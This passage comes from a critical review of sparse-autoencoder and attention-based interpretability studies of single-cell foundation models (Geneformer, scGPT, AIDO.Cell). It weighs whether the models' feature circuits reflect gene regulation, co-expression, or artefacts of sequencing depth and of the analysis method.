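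The same genes may explain a Geneformer circuit in which a "Nervous System Development" feature affects features for the proteasome and for transport within the cell. Each edge has 128 to 142 shared terms. Kendiukhov relates this circuit to neurons' dependence on protein quality control, but the input was leukaemia cells.

The nervous system feature also helps explain why the edge counts don't add up. In the published version, Kendiukhov reports 850 targets for it, the most of any Geneformer source in the K562 run. That is exactly 50 for each of the 17 later layers, as one would expect if the totals kept at most 50 edges per layer. Kendiukhov instead attributes the larger counts to pairs that recur at several layers, but a pair cannot recur because each layer has its own features.

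Kendiukhov started from features with especially rich annotations and examined about 200 circuits by hand out of 96,892 edges, so some resemblance to known pathways was likely. A stronger test would mix these cascades with others from a network with shuffled labels and ask biologists to rate them without knowing which were which.

### Does a feature affect the genes behind its name?

Kendiukhov also ran a test that depends less on storytelling. If a feature named after mitochondria really carries information about mitochondria, removing it should disturb Geneformer's predictions for mitochondrial genes more than its predictions for other genes. Kendiukhov ablated 50 well-annotated features in layer 11, one at a time in 200 cells, and recorded the change in the logits, the raw scores behind the model's predictions. The measure is

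$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{target}}|}{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{other}}|}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_{\text{target}}$ is the average change at genes that carry the feature's annotation and $\bar{\Delta}_{\text{other}}$ is the average change at all other genes.

The median score was 2.36, so a typical feature had more than twice the effect on its annotated genes as on other genes. Thirty of the 50 features scored above 2, and six scored above 10. The highest score, 114.5, was for a feature labelled as negative regulation of cell differentiation. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that features are causally necessary for the biology they are labelled with, and contrasts it with earlier experiments in which removing whole attention heads had no measurable effect on the model's behaviour.

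The main objection is that the test is circular. A feature is annotated from the 20 genes on which it is most active, and ablating it directly changes only the vectors where it is active. Suppose a feature is active on CDK1 and other division genes, so it is labeled "mitosis". Setting it to zero changes the vector for CDK1, which changes the prediction at CDK1, and CDK1 counts as a target gene. The result shows that the model uses the feature to make predictions about those genes. Any feature that the model uses locally would give the same result, even if its label described it poorly. One could avoid this circularity by measuring the effect only on genes that have the annotation but on which the feature is inactive.

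Averaging causes a separate problem because increases and decreases cancel out. If ablation moved every gene's logit up or down at random, the average over a small group would usually be further from zero than the average over a large one. In a cell with 300 target genes and 1,700 others, random changes alone would give a typical ratio of $\sqrt{1{,}700/300}$, or about 2.4. The score of 114.5 is also high largely because its denominator, an average change of only 0.002, is so small. Nine of the ten most specific features did lower their target genes' logits, which would be unlikely if the changes were purely random. Repeating the test with random gene sets of the same size would show how much of the 2.36 is due to chance.

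In scGPT, the same experiment at layer 7 gave a median of 0.98, and none of the 50 features scored above 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to the extraction step, which hadn't saved the cells' expression values, so scGPT received the value 1.0 for every gene, as if all were equally active. That could well weaken the result, but the later circuit study ran scGPT with real values, so the specificity test could be repeated with them. So far, there is evidence of specificity in only one of the two models.

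The SAE's reconstruction error may also have contributed. In this test, according to Kendiukhov's methods, the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original vector, whereas circuit tracing subtracts only the feature's contribution. Unless the comparison run used the reconstruction too, this error also shifted every prediction, and a large shift would push the ratio towards one.

### What other groups have found

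Other researchers have tested whether SAE features are biologically meaningful, mostly without tracing edges between them. The most careful evaluation is *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025), which covers scGPT and scVI, a smaller model that compresses each cell into 50 numbers. Its SAEs decompose one vector for the whole cell, so each feature is active in only some cells, and the researchers must work out which genes are responsible.

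They did this with counterfactuals. For a cell $x$ that activates feature $f$, they found a cell $x'$ whose vector was as similar as possible but in which the feature was inactive. They then replaced the expression of one gene at a time in $x$ with its value in $x'$:

$$a_g = z_f(x) - z_f(x_{g\leftarrow x'})$$

The score $a_g$ is how far the feature's activation drops when gene $g$ takes its value from the similar cell. Claye and colleagues averaged the scores over the ten cells that activated the feature most and three counterfactuals for each. Researchers more commonly list genes whose expression differs between cells with and without the feature, but some of those genes are merely expressed alongside the ones the feature responds to. Replacing genes in the order ranked by $a_g$ reduced activation faster than replacing them in the order ranked by the common method.

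An immunologist then judged 20 random features and 20 random neurons (single entries of the model's vector) from each model, without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret in both models. The immunologist and an automated enrichment test sometimes agreed closely. For one scGPT feature driven by SPRR2A, KRT13 and similar genes, the immunologist described the maturing of keratin-producing skin and lining cells, and the test returned "keratinocyte differentiation". But nearly half of the features made no sense to the immunologist or had no matching pathway, and the study relied on a single expert.

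The keratin feature is odd because the training data consisted of immune cells. Another scGPT feature from the same data got the label "myocytes", or muscle cells. Immune cells don't normally make keratin or muscle proteins, so these features may reflect RNA that leaked from neighbouring cells during preparation, or a few cells with the wrong label. The gene lists are biologically coherent, but that alone doesn't show that the cell was doing what the feature's name suggests.

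Claye and colleagues also tested how much information the features kept. Simple classifiers identified cell types about equally well from scGPT's features (86% correct) and its neurons (87%). They identified the phase of the cell cycle correctly 49% of the time from features and 48% from neurons, compared with 33% for guessing among the three phases. scGPT's input included only eight of the 97 genes that define the phases, which helps to explain the weak result and suggests caution about detailed cell-cycle circuits in scGPT when the input leaves out most of those genes.

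Kendiukhov's annotation rates lack a baseline, but *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* provides one for another expression transformer, AIDO.Cell. About 64% of the features from an SAE on layer 12 had a significant Gene Ontology match, nearly double the rate of about 34% for the raw dimensions. Because raw dimensions are not generally expected to have a clean meaning but often match anyway, a significant match is only weak evidence that a feature represents a single process.

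Yanovsky (2026), in *Dissecting AIDO.Cell*, a log of the thesis project, gives further details. Instead of always taking the top 20 genes, the project set the length of each feature's gene list with a participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}_i=\frac{\left(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4}$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on gene $j$. If a feature is equally active on $n$ genes and silent on the rest, the ratio is exactly $n$. The median was about 25 genes. The SAE's features also matched more specific terms than the raw dimensions did, but as *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026) reports, independent component analysis, a much older method for separating mixed signals, did nearly as well. So the specificity of the matches is probably a property of AIDO.Cell's vectors that several methods can bring out, which supports the claim that the model contains biological structure.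 It gives less reason to think that the SAE's particular features are the model's own units.

Nobody has a complete list of the factors that an SAE should find in real cells. Schuster therefore used simulated data, in which the variables that generated the expression values are known, to test how well SAEs recover those variables, how recovery depends on the training settings, and where the method fails. Schuster then applied SAEs to pretrained single-cell models and found features for major biological processes and subtler signals. Simulation can show that SAEs are able to find real factors, provided that real cells resemble the simulation in relevant ways.

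*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* extends the evidence to scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. The researchers used SAEs to find both technical and biological signals, and could alter features to reduce technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. This is encouraging for the biological view because it suggests that the two kinds of signal are at least partly separable. But technical features also influence the output, so influence alone isn't enough to show that a feature is biological.

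### Steering cells towards maturity

Steering amplifies a feature instead of removing it, to test whether the model's output changes as the feature's name would lead us to expect. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that amplifying and suppressing a "Viral Defense" feature in AIDO.Cell changed predicted gene expression in opposite directions. Steering a combination of features also moved CD4+ T cells, which mostly coordinate immune responses, towards the profile of CD8+ T cells, which kill infected cells.

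Kendiukhov tried something similar with maturity in Geneformer. The experiment used 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells, and 481 immune cells from Tabula Sapiens ranked by pseudotime, an estimate of how far each cell has developed based on its expression profile. In the least mature 30% of cells, Kendiukhov multiplied each feature's activation by 2 or 5 and measured the shift

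$$\Delta s=\left[\cos(z',g_{\text{late}})-\cos(z',g_{\text{early}})\right]-\left[\cos(z,g_{\text{late}})-\cos(z,g_{\text{early}})\right]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the model's logits before and after steering, and $g_{\text{early}}$ and $g_{\text{late}}$ are typical expression profiles of the least and most mature cells. A positive shift means that the output now looks more like a mature cell. These are the results for fivefold amplification:

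| Layer | Features | Average shift, in thousandths | Share of cells that moved towards maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2.82 to +0.31 | 8% to 54% |
| 5 | 2 | −0.80 and +2.79 | 43% and 91% |
| 11 | 4 | −1.45 to −0.17 | 0% to 44% |
| 17 | 3 | +0.96 to +2.46 | 100% |

All three features in layer 17 pushed every cell towards maturity, and Kendiukhov considers this causal evidence that late layers drive cells towards a mature state. But the shifts are tiny. No average shift reached 0.003, while each bracket in the formula can range from −2 to 2. Kendiukhov acknowledges that shifts this small raise doubts about biological significance, but doesn't report the natural difference between immature and mature cells on the same measure, which would be a useful comparison.

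The perfect consistency is also less surprising than it looks. Layer 17 is Geneformer's last, so the amplified feature goes almost straight to the output, and no later layer can make its effect vary between cells. If a feature's direction points slightly towards the mature profile, amplifying it will tend to shift every cell towards that profile. The evidence is then closer to three observations than to hundreds, and three features with random directions would all point towards maturity one time in eight.

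The earlier layers further complicate the biological interpretation. Kendiukhov chose all 14 features because they are more active in mature cells, but amplifying nine of them moved the output away from maturity on average. Evidently, a feature can track a process without promoting it in the model. Amplifying random directions of the same length in each layer would show whether the layer 17 result is specific to maturity.

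## The view that the circuits reflect co-expression, not gene regulation

Most of the evidence for the biological view comes from Kendiukhov's circuits, but Kendiukhov also ran the tests that count most against its strongest version. On the co-expression view, Geneformer and scGPT have learned which genes tend to be active in the same cells, and a feature circuit is this co-expression information spread over several layers. Such a circuit could match known pathways, because genes in one pathway are often active together, and still be useless for predicting the effect of turning down one of those genes.

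### Why co-expression leaves the direction open

Feature 3607, the layer 0 feature for DNA replication and repair, has E2F1, MCM4 and MCM6 among its top genes. E2F1 encodes a transcription factor that switches on genes for copying DNA. MCM4 and MCM6 are two of those genes, and their proteins form part of the machine that unwinds the DNA. Write $E$, $M$ and $N$ for the expression of E2F1, MCM4 and MCM6, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that E2F1 drives the other two:

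$$M = 0.8E + 0.6\varepsilon_1,\qquad N = 0.8E + 0.6\varepsilon_2$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are independent noise. E2F1 then has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other genes, and MCM4 and MCM6 have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although neither affects the other.

Now suppose that MCM4 raises E2F1, which in turn raises MCM6:

$$E = 0.8M + 0.6\varepsilon_1,\qquad N = 0.8E + 0.6\varepsilon_2$$

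All three correlations stay the same. If the noise follows a bell curve, the two arrangements produce identical populations of cells, and no number of unperturbed profiles could tell them apart. Two knockdowns could:

| Arrangement | Effect of turning down MCM4 | Effect of turning down E2F1 |
|---|---|---|
| E2F1 drives MCM4 and MCM6 | Neither other gene changes | MCM4 and MCM6 fall |
| MCM4 drives E2F1, which drives MCM6 | E2F1 and MCM6 fall | Only MCM6 falls |
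| MCM6 drives E2F1, which drives MCM4 | Neither other gene changes | Only MCM4 falls |
| The cell cycle drives all three | Neither other gene changes | Neither other gene changes |

The last row gives the same correlations if E2F1 tracks the cell cycle exactly. In all four rows, the best prediction of a hidden MCM6 value is 0.8 times the value of E2F1, so the masking task doesn't train a model to distinguish the rows. Unperturbed data can rule out some arrangements. For example, if MCM4 and MCM6 each raised E2F1 independently, they would not be correlated with each other. But these clues are hard to use when thousands of genes share causes that nobody measured.

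The order in which genes change might show which one regulates the other. In the supplement to a preprint on attention, Kendiukhov ordered immune cells by pseudotime and checked whether transcription factors changed before their known targets. Only 12 of 56 pairs had a consistent order, and the average score was no better than for random pairs of genes.

Ablation doesn't settle the direction either, because it intervenes on the model. A model that uses MCM4 to predict MCM6 will lower its estimate of MCM6 without MCM4. The direction of an edge comes from the order of the layers, since an ablation can only affect later ones. Kendiukhov found 300 edges from DNA damage features to cell cycle features, all with the target in a later layer, and took this to confirm that Geneformer encodes the order of events in a cell. But the method can't produce an edge to an earlier layer, so a fairer test would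 also count the edges from cell cycle features to DNA damage features.

A second comparison in the circuit study is equally uninformative, because the overlap it finds is close to what chance would produce. Kendiukhov reports that 91% to 95% of the features affected by ablation also have co-activation links from the source layer, and concludes that the two methods validate each other. A supporter of the co-expression view might cite the same figures as evidence that the edges are just co-activation. At layer 5, however, 4,101 of the 4,608 features had such links, so about 89% of features picked at random would have them, compared with 90.6% of those affected by ablation. At the other two layer pairs, the two figures differ by at most half a percentage point.

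### A baseline that ignores which gene was turned down

The first large test used attention weights instead of SAE features. Each of Geneformer's 18 layers has 18 attention heads, and each head assigns every pair of genes in a cell a weight that determines how much one gene's vector influences the other's. Researchers have often treated a high weight as a sign of regulation. The results are also relevant to feature circuits, because a change at one gene's position can affect another's only through attention.

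In February 2026, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared these weights with the K562 CRISPRi screen. For each gene turned down in the screen, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention weight and checked whether the genes that responded came near the top. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen responding gene ranks above a randomly chosen non-responding one:

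$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{responding}}>s_{\text{non-responding}})$$

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across 280 knockdowns, attention in layer 13 scored 0.704 and rank correlation between genes scored 0.703. Ranking the genes by their variance in unperturbed cells scored 0.881.

The variance ranking is the same for every knockdown, so it contains no information about which gene the researchers turned down, yet it predicts the responses far better than attention does. Genes whose expression is high or varies a lot are more likely to show a detectable change after almost any disturbance. Attention could therefore reach 0.704 by favouring responsive genes in general, without representing any regulatory links.

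Kendiukhov then asked whether attention adds anything once a predictor already has each gene's mean expression, variance and share of zero counts. It did not, in 559,720 pairs of knockdown and gene. The same held in RPE1 cells, a line from the lining of the retina:

| Measure (AUROC unless stated) | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
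| Three gene-level properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Attention, among genes matched on those properties | 0.609 | 0.568 |

In the RPE1 column, attention beats correlation by nine points, which is the best evidence that it captures more than co-expression. But the advantage nearly disappears when each responding gene is compared with non-responding genes of similar mean, variance and share of zeros. Attention then scores 0.568 and correlation 0.561. Kendiukhov concludes that attention in RPE1 cells is a better proxy for general responsiveness than correlation is. In a smaller K562 screen that raised gene expression instead of lowering it, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

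These results are strong evidence against using attention to predict knockdowns, but weaker evidence that attention is co-expression. Correlation also added nothing to the gene-level properties, so the test cannot show which of the two kinds of information attention contains. And two rankings can have the same AUROC without resembling each other.

It is also unclear whether the test could have detected regulation. The preprint had no decisive positive control, as Kendiukhov acknowledged. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the version that *BMC Genomics* published in July, added one, a simulation of 300 genes with 20 transcription factors and known targets. Pairwise scores raised the AUROC there by 0.45 to 0.52, so the test can find a strong signal. However, Kendiukhov rescaled the simulated genes so that variance carried no information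 about the targets, which left plenty of room for pairwise scores to raise the AUROC. In the real screen, gene-level properties already score 0.895, and a faint regulatory signal would be much harder to detect.

### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked all 324 attention heads by how well their weights matched the regulatory pairs in TRRUST, then removed the top-ranked ones. If those heads encoded most of what Geneformer had learned about regulation, removing them should have made the attention scores worse at predicting knockdowns. Removing the top 5, 10 or 20 heads left the AUROC at 0.703 or 0.704, and removing the top 50 did not lower it significantly (0.701). Removing 20 random heads did lower it significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov infers that the heads that best match TRRUST matter less than random ones, and that Geneformer spreads the relevant computation across the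 whole network.

The order of the layers may be a simpler explanation. The starting score of 0.704 is the score for layer 13, so Kendiukhov probably read the attention weights there throughout. Changes to later layers can't affect layer 13, which would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLP in layer 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. The match with TRRUST is also strongest in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect the score, while the random heads include many from early layers. When Kendiukhov checked that the interventions worked, removing the TRRUST heads changed Geneformer's final output 23 times as much as removing random heads, as one might expect if the TRRUST heads are closer to the output.

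The journal version extends the experiment to scGPT, with recovery of TRRUST pairs as the outcome instead. Here, removing the 20 top-ranked heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney cells and 0.101 in brain cells, from starting values of about 0.8. Removing 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 respectively, with wide variation between random draws. Kendiukhov reasonably concludes that scGPT's top-ranked heads are not special. The Geneformer experiment needs to be repeated with an outcome from the model's last layer.

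### A narrower claim in the journal version

The preprint's title says that attention captures co-expression "rather than unique regulatory signal". The journal title says only that attention scores "add no incremental value over gene-level features" for predicting the targets of a perturbation. The change reflects a distinction between recovering known pairs of transcription factor and target from a database and predicting which genes will change after a knockdown. A regulator's real target may not change after a knockdown, for example if the cell compensates for the loss of the regulator.

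Attention does better on the first task. In layer 15 of Geneformer, it matches TRRUST with an AUROC of 0.75, and Kendiukhov found that 97% of this signal remained after controlling for the correlation between each pair of genes. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that attention reflects only co-expression. Attention in layer 13 also scored above chance for each of nine transcription factors with at least four known targets among the genes tested, with an average of 0.654.

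In the same study, however, controlling for gene-level expression statistics in K562 cells removed about 76% of attention's above-chance match with TRRUST, lowering the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54. In RPE1 cells, the AUROC averaged only 0.559 across 54 transcription factors. So attention seems to contain some information about regulation that pairwise correlation misses, but much of its apparent success comes from properties of single genes.

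Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) still repeat the broader reading in *From Observation to Insight*, citing the attention study as showing that circuits in Geneformer and scGPT reflect co-expression instead of the causal pathways of gene regulation. They conclude that interpretability research is about "interpreting the model, not the world". That lesson holds whichever title one prefers, but the attention study tested attention weights and did not trace feature circuits.

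TRRUST is itself a limited reference. In the preprint's supplement, Kendiukhov counts only 51 TRRUST pairs among about 3.7 million possible pairs in one set of kidney genes. A correct prediction counts as an error if the pair is not yet in the database. On brain data, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, two programs designed to infer regulatory networks, scored 0.523 and 0.526 against the databases, while attention scored 0.524 and plain correlation 0.521. Since even the specialised methods did hardly better than chance, a foundation model's low score may be largely due to the reference, particularly if its entries come from other tissues.

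Incompleteness lowers every method's score, though, so it doesn't make co-expression evidence of regulation. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, an independent evaluation, likewise warns against treating a co-expression network built from scGPT's gene vectors as a regulatory network.

### Do features respond to the right transcription factors?

The feature study addressed this question for SAE features. For each of 100 genes knocked down in the K562 screen, including 48 transcription factors listed in TRRUST, Kendiukhov ran 20 cells through Geneformer. A feature in layer 11 counted as responding if the difference between its activation in these cells and in control cells was statistically significant and above a minimum size. A transcription factor passed if the top genes of a responding feature included more of the factor's TRRUST targets than expected.

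Ninety-two of the 100 knockdowns changed at least one feature, with an average of 2.5 features each. Only three of the 48 transcription factors (MAX, PHB2 and SRF) passed the test. Kendiukhov calls this the central negative finding and interprets it to mean that Geneformer detects that a cell has changed but does not encode which targets should change.

Kendiukhov doesn't say how many of the 48 factors would pass by chance, and compares the three passes only with the study's own target of 30%. With one uncorrected test per factor at the 5% level, about 2.4 factors would pass by chance, and three or more would pass 43% of the time. If each responding feature had its own test, nearly six factors could pass by chance. The true chance rate may be lower, because tests on short gene lists often can't produce a p-value near 5%, and any correction for multiple tests would lower it further. Three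 passes are therefore weak evidence that the features encode any regulation.

A dictionary trained on a single leukaemia line might lack features for many transcription factors, so Kendiukhov repeated the test with the mixed dictionary. Five factors passed in layer 11, none of them among the original three. The other layers tested did worse:

| Dictionary | Layer | Factors that passed, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
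| K562 | 11 | 3 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 |
| Mixed | 11 | 5 |
| Mixed | 17 | 1 |

Across all four layers, the mixed dictionary passed 10 of 192 tests (5.2%). The low total and the complete turnover in layer 11 look much like noise. Kendiukhov instead treats the rise from three to five as a marginal improvement and concludes that Geneformer's own representations are the bottleneck, since better SAE training data barely helped.

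That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Geneformer's input was the expression profile of a cell that had already responded to the knockdown, so it did not have to predict the effect. If turning down SRF had clearly lowered the expression of SRF's targets, those genes would have moved down the ranked list, and features for them could have changed without Geneformer encoding anything about SRF. A failure can therefore come from a weak response in the cells, the small sample of 20 cells, or gaps in TRRUST. The 92% detection rate also needs a baseline, such as how often 20 unperturbed cells differ from the controls by the same rule.

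### Testing the circuits gene by gene

The most direct test is in the circuit study, where Kendiukhov converted edges between features into predictions about genes. For each edge, he paired the top ten genes of the source feature with the top ten of the target feature, giving up to 100 gene pairs. If ablating the source feature lowers the target feature, then turning down a source gene should lower the expression of the target genes. Dropping pairs with little support left 975,369 predictions. The screen had turned down 599 of the source genes, so Kendiukhov could check 282,250 pairs.

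| Measure | Result | Value to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that changed in the predicted direction | 56.4% | 50%, or more if the signs are unbalanced |
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured size | 0.038 | 0 |
| Source genes whose predicted targets were enriched among responders | 36 of 599 | About 30 |

The comparison value in the last row is the number of source genes expected to count as enriched by chance. Kendiukhov counted a source gene as enriched if its p-value was below 0.05, without correcting for the number of genes tested, and 5% of 599 is about 30. The standard deviation is about 5, so 36 is unremarkable.

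The sign accuracy looks better than chance, but 50% is the right baseline only if at least one of the two sets of signs is evenly split. About 80% of the edges in the main Geneformer run predict a fall. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of the measured changes were also falls. Predictions with no relation to the measurements would then agree with them at a rate of

$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$$

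This is almost exactly what Kendiukhov observed. Kendiukhov doesn't report what proportion of the measured changes were decreases, so we can't tell whether the 56.4% contains any real signal. The same problem applies to the 57.3% for predictions that Geneformer and scGPT share.

The rank correlation of 0.038 has a p-value below $10^{-92}$, but with 282,250 pairs even a trivial correlation would be statistically significant. The predicted ranks account for only about 0.14% of the variation in the measured ones (0.038 squared). Kendiukhov calls this "biologically negligible" and concludes that the models capture which processes occur together but not which gene regulates which.

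Supporters of the biological reading can fairly object that the screen measures gene expression only after it has settled, when feedback may have already returned a direct target to its original level. This would weaken the agreement even for a perfect map of direct regulation. The screen is still informative, because variance alone predicts the responding genes well, but some of the edges could be right despite a poor score.

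Converting the circuits to gene pairs also makes the test too strict. Ablating a feature removes a contribution that many genes share, whereas CRISPRi turns down one gene. Damage-response activity could affect the G2/M transition even if some of the 100 gene pairs that the conversion produces are wrong. Since the SAE groups genes that occur together, many of the ten source genes may mark a process rather than drive it. In the E2F1 example, turning down MCM4 would not change MCM6, even though a feature containing both genes does track DNA replication.

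The most important reply is that the co-expression of pathway members is itself biology. Cells make MCM4 and MCM6 together because the two proteins work in one complex. A model that groups them has learned something true, and a biologist could use such groups to guess what an unfamiliar gene does. The negative tests count against the claim that circuits match cause and effect in cells, but they barely weaken the claim that circuits match known groupings of genes.

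Co-expression is only a rough guide to shared function. In a mixed tissue sample, the expression of any two genes active only in B cells will rise and fall together, even if their functions differ. A circuit built from co-expression reflects these correlations and those caused by sequencing depth.

### Models trained on perturbation data

If unperturbed profiles cannot determine which gene regulates which, the obvious remedy is to train on knockdowns, as Kendiukhov recommends. Prediction benchmarks also support the idea. Posner and colleagues point to evidence that foundation models do not yet outperform simpler methods at predicting the effects of perturbations. In the best-known benchmark, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five single-cell foundation models with deliberately simple baselines and found that none of the models did better. For genes whose knockdown was not in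 the training data, one baseline just predicted the average response to the knockdowns that were. Pretraining on cell atlases gave little benefit over random gene vectors, whereas a linear model improved when its gene vectors came from another perturbation dataset.

One reply to such benchmarks is that their scores give little weight to the small differences between knockdowns. If most knockdowns in a cell line cause a similar stress response, a model can score high by predicting the average response. This objection is strong, but it also makes high scores from newer models harder to interpret.

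*Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) describes one such model, which combines DNA sequence information with expression data and learns from CRISPRi experiments in K562 cells. For five genes held out entirely, the predicted and measured effects of turning them down had an average correlation of 0.84. The model's attention also concentrated on known regulatory stretches of DNA. Ota recovered the regulatory network of GFI1B, a transcription factor important in blood cells, with 6.6 times as many known members as expected by chance.

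These results are much better than those of Geneformer's circuits, as one would expect if intervention data supply the missing direction. But the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Ota correlates predicted effects with measured ones across genes, so a response common to most K562 knockdowns could produce much of the 0.84. A more informative test would check whether the model predicts better than the average training response does, on more than five held-out genes. Ota also examined attention maps and gradients, not circuits of SAE features, so the result doesn't validate the circuits in Geneformer or scGPT. It does suggest that those circuits' failure on knockdowns may owe more to the models' training data than to the transformer design.

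## The view that the circuits reflect the measurements and the method

Some co-expression comes from differences in sequencing depth, and a model that predicts hidden genes will learn that pattern along with the biology. SAEs, enrichment tests and the edge rule might also turn almost any well-organised set of vectors into named features joined by edges. Someone who holds this view can accept that Geneformer and scGPT have learned some biology but still deny that the circuits are good evidence of it.

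### Sequencing depth in the models' predictions

Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, looked for the simplest formula that would reproduce a network's predictions. They trained six-layer transformers on about 200,000 cells from ten collections of human tissue, which they call cohorts. Much like scGPT, the networks predict which of 50 bins, from lowest to highest in the cell, a hidden gene belongs to. The formula for gene $g$ in cell $c$ is

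$$\hat{y}_{cg}=\mu_g+b_g+\sum_{k=1}^{3}v_{gk}\,u_{ck}$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the gene's average bin in the cohort and $b_g$ is a fixed correction for that gene. The three numbers $u_{c1}$, $u_{c2}$ and $u_{c3}$ describe the cell as a whole, and each $v_{gk}$ is the gene's response to one of them. A linear formula computes the three numbers from the visible genes. No term represents one gene acting on another.

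Zhang and colleagues scored the formula on how well it matched the network's output, whether or not that output was correct:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(T-S)^2}{\sum(T-P)^2}$$

$T$ is the network's prediction, $S$ is the formula's and $P$ is the cohort average. On cells from 59 donors held out of training, the gene corrections alone scored 0.29, and adding the three cell-level numbers raised the score to 0.80. Independently trained copies of the network scored only 0.84 against one another, so the formula captures nearly everything reproducible about them.

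Sequencing depth accounts for most of what the three numbers add. The logarithm of the number of detected genes accounts for 68% of it. Including broad cell type raises this to 85%, and also including measures of cell quality, such as the share of RNA from mitochondria, raises it to 96%.

The networks need information about sequencing depth because the right rank to predict for a gene with a count of one changes with depth, even if the cell's biology doesn't. Suppose that 80% of the genes detected in a shallowly sequenced cell have a count of one. Random tie-breaking puts those genes at the 40th percentile of the cell on average. If the laboratory sequenced the same cell more deeply, perhaps only half of the detected genes would have a count of one, and those genes would average the 25th percentile.

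Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding half of the visible counts in each cell while keeping the hidden genes and their correct answers the same. The networks' predictions shifted by about three quarters of their usual spread. The formula, fitted to untouched cells, predicted these shifts with an $R^2$ of 0.78, or 0.81 when only a quarter of the counts remained.

They also checked whether the gene responses $v_{gk}$ followed known biology. For each of 1,801 pathways and other gene sets, they tested whether its genes clustered at one end of the response scale. No set's genes did after they adjusted for how abundant each gene is and how often it is detected.

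These results apply most directly to the small networks. In the pretrained scGPT, the three numbers explain 47% of what remains after the gene corrections, compared with 76% for the small networks on the same five cohorts. Cell type matters more than depth in scGPT, and the formula predicts the effect of discarding counts less well (0.47 and 0.56). The formula also becomes less adequate with longer training. After three passes over a million cells, the small networks' gain over cohort averages was 70% larger, and three numbers reproduced only 0.70 of the networks' function.

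Zhang and colleagues did not fit the formula to Geneformer, which was trained on about a hundred times as many cells. Pathway knowledge could also account for the part of the predictions that the formula misses. Their finding shows that a network can predict hidden genes fairly well without pathway circuits, so good predictions alone don't imply that a model contains such circuits.

They did run one relevant test, on a smaller version of the current Geneformer. They gave it each cell's detected genes in random order, which removes the ranking. Simple classifiers trained on the model's vectors identified cell types at least as well as with the original order. It helps explain this result that about 64% of the nonzero counts in their tissue data were single molecules. If two genes in a cell both have a count of one, their order in Geneformer's list depends only on their medians in the training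 set, so it is the same in every such cell. Much of the difference between cells' lists therefore comes from which genes were detected, and detection depends heavily on sequencing depth.

Depth also has biological causes. Larger cells contain more RNA, and a cell about to divide typically contains more RNA than a cell that has just divided. In a single cell line such as K562, depth probably varies with the cell cycle, so a feature for cell division could partly represent depth.

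Several of the most connected features in scGPT, including one with 6,050 edges, have names related to mitochondrial energy production, and Kendiukhov infers that scGPT organises its representation around energy metabolism. But laboratories also use the mitochondrial share of RNA to spot damaged cells, which tend to lose their other RNA first, so these features may partly reflect cell damage. Researchers could identify the features that mostly track sequencing depth by discarding some of the counts in the same cells and recording which features change.

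### Random directions also match pathways

Zhang and colleagues also tested common interpretability methods against matched controls. To test dictionaries, they trained TopK SAEs with 1,024 features, 32 of them active at a time, and compared them with 1,024 random directions. The activation of a random direction is how far a gene's vector points along it, with negative values set to zero. They ran the same enrichment tests on the top genes of both. They also trained each SAE twice and counted a feature as reproduced if the other dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.9.

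| Network and layer | SAE features that match a pathway | Random directions that match a pathway | SAE features reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, layer 3 | 9.0% | 39.1% | About 0.1% |
| Small network, layer 6 | 12.6% | 39.8% | About 0.1% |
| scGPT, layer 6 | 40.4% | 43.3% | 4.6% |
| scGPT, layer 12 | 35.1% | 50.5% | 2.8% |

Random directions matched pathways more often than trained features did in all four cases. This may be because a trained model places related genes near one another, so the genes furthest along almost any direction tend to be related. If so, a match would be evidence that the model's vectors contain biological structure, but not that the SAE has found the units the model itself uses.

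The comparison is somewhat biased against the SAEs. A random direction is active on roughly half of gene positions, while an SAE feature is active on about 3%. The top genes of a random direction may therefore include more of the common genes that databases describe in detail. Keeping only the 32 strongest random directions at each position would make the two sets more comparable. The result also varies by model. In AIDO.Cell, the SAE's features matched Gene Ontology terms nearly twice as often as the raw dimensions did. Still, Kendiukhov's annotation rates need the same control.

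The same control weakens the claim that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to SVD, because none of the random directions in the small networks matched an SVD direction either.

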